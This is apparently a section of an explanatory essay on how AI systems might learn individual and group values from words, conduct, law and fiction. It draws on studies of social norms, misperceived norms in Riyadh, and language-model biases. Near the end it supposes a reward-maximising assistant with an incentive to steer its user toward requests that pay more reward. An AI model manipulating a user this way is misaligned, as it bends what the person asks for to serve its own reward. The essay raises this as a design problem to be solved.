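When a system that follows people's choices is better at predicting their choices, or a feed that follows their stated wishes gets better reviews, the result is partly due to measuring success with the same kind of evidence the system follows. A result is more informative when a system that follows one kind of evidence does well on a measure based on the other.

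Words and deeds each gave some information about the other. Twitter's algorithm followed conduct, yet users said they wanted the tweets it chose slightly more than the most recent ones, except in politics. The lottery instructions were only words, but they predicted conduct much better than guessing would have. Viewers with Compass spent most of their time on the kinds of video they had asked for. These results count against dismissing words as empty talk or deeds as mere error.

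Morewedge and colleagues argue for combining the two, because behaviour includes habits that people disown and people often can't explain what they like. That seems right, but the lottery agent with both sources did worse than the one with past choices alone. It had no account of why a person's words and conduct might differ, and so no basis for choosing between them when they did. None of these studies tested a full theory of why words and deeds differ by comparing it, on real people, with words alone and deeds alone. The two-system model of users and the anchored model of Twitter notifications are both places to start.

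The studies also address a milder problem than Maya's. They concern which lottery, article or tweet people want, and hardly ever what people think they or anyone else *ought* to do. The work on political tweets comes closest, since many readers would say that hostility to opponents is bad for the country, but the survey measured what they wanted to see, not what they thought was right. No study of this kind has yet shown that an assistant serves people better by holding them to a norm they profess and break.

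The company with two versions of Maya's assistant could run such a test. With her agreement, it could hold her notifications in randomly chosen weeks and let them through in the others. It could count how often she picked up her phone, ask her and her family separately each Sunday how the week's dinners had gone, and see whether she renewed the arrangement when it was due to lapse.

The answers might well conflict, as they did for the readers who enjoyed one article more but felt better off for reading another. Suppose that in the weeks without notifications Maya enjoys dinner a little less, thinks the evenings were better spent, and renews. A designer judging by enjoyment would call the trial a failure, while one judging by renewal would call it a success. The company should therefore write down which result will count before the trial starts, and ask Maya whether she agrees.

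## Group norms learned from text, law and fiction

Maya can tell the company which result should count, but nobody can answer that question for a whole town or country. AI systems still have to work out what groups value, often from their laws, news and novels. Like Maya, a group can profess a norm and break it. It can also keep up a norm that most members privately reject, because each thinks the others accept it.

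### What others do and what others approve of

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one should do. Normative expectations can include beliefs about whether others might punish someone who doesn't comply. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, apply the distinction to child marriage. A father might arrange a marriage for his fifteen-year-old daughter because most girls in the village marry by that age, or because he thinks his neighbours would call him a bad father if he waited. In either case, he could privately think that she should finish school.

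In Bicchieri's theory, a practice is a social norm when people follow it because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should, and wouldn't want to follow it otherwise. People's allegiance to moral norms, by contrast, doesn't depend on what others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates this with excuses. "I didn't pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but few people would accept a soldier's excuse that he killed prisoners because his comrades did.

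People usually approve of what most people do, so it is hard to tell whether they are influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they expect others to approve of. Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, tested this with a dictator game in which each player had $10 to divide. Some players read that 60 percent of the dividers in an earlier session had shared the money about equally, and others read that 60 percent had kept nearly as much as they could. Other messages reported what 60 percent had said dividers *should* do. The researchers kept all the messages true by choosing different past sessions to report.

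When the two expectations conflicted, players' choices followed what they expected other dividers to do, and their expectations about what others would approve of had no significant effect. Bicchieri and colleagues report that a player who expected 50 percent of the others to share fairly was about 6 percent more likely to do so than one who expected 45 percent.

The published version, *Do the Right Thing* (2008), reports that normative expectations had no significant effect after controlling for empirical ones. Hearing that people approve of sharing could still make a player expect more sharing, and so affect her choice indirectly. The receiver also couldn't refuse the money or punish the divider, whereas a disapproving neighbour can do serious harm to a father in a village. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* warns that saying such experiments measure social norms overstates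 what they do.

Still, the result suggests how to interpret a town where everyone condemns bribery but pays bribes. A resident may pay only because others do, much as Maya picks up her phone when the rest of the table is scrolling. In that case, the resident's payments are poor evidence that she has no objection to bribery.

Asking people about their neighbours can also mislead a learner, because people's expectations of others are often wrong. In another experiment that Bicchieri and colleagues describe, one player could offer another an even split of $10, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. The players making the offers guessed that 79 percent of the others would call the coin fair, but only 52 percent did. *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games* found that people expected others to contribute less to a common fund than people ought to, and contributed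 even less themselves, so a learner that asked them how generous people are would have got too high an estimate.

### When people are wrong about what their neighbours think

"Preference falsification" is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of what other people find acceptable. Maya's praise of phone-free dinners in front of her mother-in-law resembles this, but when many people do it, they also mislead one another. The result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Kuran's example was the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but thought that others supported it.

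Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for something similar in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives work. They anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area, where each man knew 15 of the other 29 on average. Of these men, 87 percent agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". The researchers also paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in their session agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

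The researchers then told half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing so in malls for 20 percent more pay. Before making the offer, the company told some of the women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

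| Outcome | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband chose the job-matching app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife later interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Female job-seeker chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Female job-seeker turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The increase in sign-ups for the app came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives were employed a few months later, and it relied on husbands' reports of their wives' job applications and interviews.

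Information about other people could change what a man does without changing his values, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose his wife's taking a job is worth 3 units to him, but he expects to lose 1 unit for every 10 percent of neighbours who he thinks disapprove. If he thinks 40 percent disapprove, he expects to lose 4 units and says no to the job. If he then learns that only 13 percent do, the expected loss falls to 1.3 units and he says yes.

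The men may have given researchers the answer they thought educated people wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in their national survey of about 1,500 men by giving some of them a list of political positions and asking only how many they supported. For half of these men, the list also included women working outside the home. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of how many men support that position, without revealing which ones do. For example, averages of 2 on the short list and 2.8 on the long one would mean 80 percent support. The survey's estimate was in fact 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly.

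A man can also think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home, which may be why most of the informed men took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. The results also fall short of the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance, since a man can underestimate his neighbours' support and still think that most of them agree with him.

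A value learner that relied on public words and conduct would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. In the national survey, only 4 percent of the men had a wife who worked outside the home. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men had much larger misperceptions. Both the conduct and the silence could easily have passed for disapproval. Krasheninnikov's algorithm, which assigns high confidence where words and behaviour agree, might well have assigned it to the wrong conclusion here, and would have needed private answers to avoid the error.

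Correcting people's beliefs may not be enough to end an unpopular norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* explains that philosophers often treat norms as resting on self-fulfilling expectations, and that some norms persist despite being widely unpopular. In Bicchieri's account of honour killing, every family might be better off if all abandoned the practice, but a family that does so alone faces ridicule and exclusion.

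### The posted, driven and ticketed speed

Laws and customs can change at different times, so laws can mislead a learner even though they seem an easier source, stating who must do what and what the penalty is. Bursztyn and colleagues note that until 2011 Saudi law required a woman to have a guardian's permission to take a job, and that many firms kept asking for it afterwards. A learner that read only the current law would have missed this requirement, which still affected whether women got work.

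Police and courts cost money, so when a society pays them to pursue one offence and ignores another, that adds some evidence about which rule it cares about more. This applies the economists' argument about costly choices to governments.

Suppose the posted limit on a certain road is 60 miles an hour. These invented figures describe one day's traffic.

| Speed | Cars | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or below | 150 | 0 |
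| 61 to 70 | 600 | 0 |
| 71 to 75 | 200 | 2 |
| Above 75 | 50 | 10 |

A learner that read only the statute would infer a norm that 85 percent of drivers break, while one that watched only the traffic would infer that most people like to drive between 61 and 70. The tickets suggest that the police tolerate speeds up to 70 and begin to care somewhere above that. But the learner needs the traffic count to interpret the tickets, because drivers above 75 got five times as many as those between 71 and 75, yet each was twenty times as likely to get one.

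The police may let people drive at 68 because speedometers are inaccurate, because the force is short of staff, or because officers think 68 is fine. If they watch only one poor district, the tickets mostly show whose speeding the town is willing to punish. None of the three columns shows what drivers think of one another.

To find that out, the learner could ask drivers whether it is wrong to do 68 on this road, then reward them for correctly guessing how the others answered. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest this method for villages, with a pound of dried figs as the prize. If most drivers think 68 is fine and expect others to agree, the limit of 60 is a law but not a social norm. If most privately think 68 is too fast but believe hardly anyone else does, they are misjudging each other's views, as people did in Riyadh.

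The drivers may also disagree. If half think the limit should be 50 and half think it should be 70, an average of 60 represents nobody. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) address this by grouping people who weigh values similarly. For each pair of possible courses of action, their algorithm uses people's answers about which one they prefer overall and which one better serves each value, such as safety. It assumes that people nearly agree about what counts as safe and disagree mainly about how much safety matters. The researchers tested it in simulated societies. In a real one, the learner would have to collect the answers privately, or it might group people by what they are willing to admit.

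### Breaches in stories

Fiction is unusually rich evidence about how people judge one another. A speeding ticket records a breach and a penalty, but a novel can also include the driver's excuse, her passenger's silence and what the neighbours said afterwards. Fiction is poor evidence of how often people do things, however, because murder is common in novels and minor speeding is rarely mentioned.

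The learner also has to work out whose judgement it is reading. Huckleberry Finn, who narrates his own story, concludes that he was wicked to protect Jim, but Mark Twain counted on his readers to disagree. A learner that took Huck's verdict as Twain's would learn the morality of Huck's town and miss Twain's criticism of it. Reviews and classroom discussions of the novel would help, because they show what readers thought of Huck's conscience.

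Researchers sometimes write fiction to study a group's norms. Bicchieri and colleagues propose telling people about Mr. Badji, whose fifteen-year-old daughter is still at school when a respectable family asks for her to marry their son. In some versions, most girls in the village marry before they are sixteen, and in others most finish high school first. The versions also vary what the villagers say a good father does. The researchers then ask what Mr. Badji will do and what he should do. People may answer more honestly about him than about themselves, and by comparing versions the researchers can estimate how much it matters what people expect others to do and what they expect others to approve of. The method relies on people imagining that Mr. Badji would act as they would.

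### What language models absorb

Language models learn from statutes, court reports, novels, advice columns and complaints. In these texts, people write much more about what they ought to do, and about shocking failures to do it, than about ordinary behaviour such as driving home slightly over the speed limit. A model could therefore easily confuse how people behave with how they think people should behave.

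In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers shifted from what was statistically likely towards an ideal, including for new concepts introduced only in the prompt. People have a similar bias, but the models' ideals didn't always match theirs.

Suppose parents check their phones at an average of 12 out of 20 dinners and think the ideal is 2. A model that weights the average at 70 percent and the ideal at 30 percent will output 9.

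0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9

The answer of 9 is wrong both as a forecast and as a statement of the norm. A learner can't recover the usual figure and the ideal from it either, because a usual figure of 10.5 and an ideal of 5.5 would also give 9. It would do better to ask the model about each separately and check the usual figure against a record of real dinners.

Ryan Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models have a related bias, overestimating how rational people are. A model with this bias would tend to make the simple Boltzmann learner's mistake and attribute Maya's eighteen pickups to her wanting her phone, even though its training text probably includes thousands of accounts of people giving in to temptation.

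More recent work suggests that models are also poor stand-ins for a population. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more inclined to cooperate than people are, and that a society of models was more homogeneous than a human one. It tested how the models themselves behave rather than what they predict about people. But some researchers use models in place of survey respondents, and anyone who did so to predict contributions to a common fund would probably overestimate them.

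*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies one reason why simulated populations misrepresent real ones. A model might correctly estimate that 85 percent of drivers exceed the limit on a road, but if a researcher asks it a thousand times to play a random driver, it may give almost the same answer every time. The paper traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. A learner that uses a model as a source on group norms should therefore ask it for the whole distribution in one answer, rather than have it simulate individuals one at a time. The distribution it describes may still be biased towards the ideal.

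### Standards for a role

Designers could ask what a system in a particular job ought to do, instead of trying to work out what people really prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose aligning AI systems with normative standards that fit their social roles and that the people affected should negotiate. They argue that preferences are a poor foundation because they derive from people's values and reasons, change as people learn and reflect, and are sometimes morally unacceptable.

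They also think developers already do something like this without admitting it. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of answers and describe this as learning human preferences. But as *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains their argument, the ratings are based on standards for a good assistant, not on what any individual rater wants.

On the road with the 60 limit, a system that forecasts traffic should predict that most cars will travel between 61 and 70. A driving school's car should keep to 60. A navigation assistant might show the limit, warn the driver when she exceeds it and let her choose her speed. Designers can make these choices without deciding whether drivers truly prefer the speed they drive or the one they vote for.

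Similarly, a standard for personal assistants might require Maya's assistant to follow instructions she can revoke, keep her dinner records private, and get her agreement before enforcing a norm on her. The assistant would still need evidence about what she wants, and *Positive Alignment* stresses that preferences remain informative on this view. But the standard would limit the harm the assistant could do while it is unsure what she wants.

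Writing a separate reward function for each role isn't enough to achieve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system whose reward *R*(*s*, *c*) depends on the situation *s* and the context *c*, such as the instruction it is following, and which tries to maximise the total over time:

*U* = *R*(*s*₁, *c*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *c*₂) + … + *R*(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ).

If the assistant can earn 5 points by holding Maya's notifications and only 2 by helping with her tax return, it has a reason to steer her towards asking about notifications. One proposed remedy is a system that ranks outcomes within each sequence of contexts but has no preference between different sequences, so it gains nothing by changing what she asks for. Its proponents acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale.

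The most troubling objection to role standards is that the people who write them may be unjust or insincere. In Huck's Missouri, slaveholders helped to make the law, and a standard for a good servant or a good neighbour would have required returning Jim to his owner. People also write rules they don't intend to follow, like the manager who wants his staff to answer email at midnight. A system that learned its role from existing codes could therefore enforce other people's hypocrisy, or their power, in the name of neutrality.

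Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want people to negotiate standards, which is different from copying the ones already in force. *Positive Alignment* adds that designers should justify the standards and base them on fair deliberation among those affected, and asks how communities with different ideas of a good life can themselves set the standards for the models that serve them. In a fair negotiation, Jim would have had a say, and the manager would have had to defend his rule to the people it kept awake. Relying on preferences wouldn't reliably avoid domination either, since people often learn what to want from those who have power over them.

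This reply is right about what would make a standard legitimate, but open negotiation can reproduce the problem it is supposed to solve. If thirty men from one of the Riyadh sessions met to write the standard for an AI careers adviser, about 26 of them would privately support women working outside the home. But if enough of those 26 thought they were in a minority, the group might still agree on an adviser that steered women towards jobs at home. An anonymous vote before the discussion, with the result read aloud, would make this much less likely.

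A secret ballot helps less against domination, because powerful people can decide who gets to vote. A vote among thirty husbands would still leave out their wives, who are the ones looking for work. In its experiment, the survey company went directly to the women.

Maya's family could negotiate a standard for their assistant too. Before they discuss it, the assistant could ask each of them privately whether they would like phones kept off the table, and how many of the others they think would say yes. Her son may want this as much as she does but assume he is the only one.
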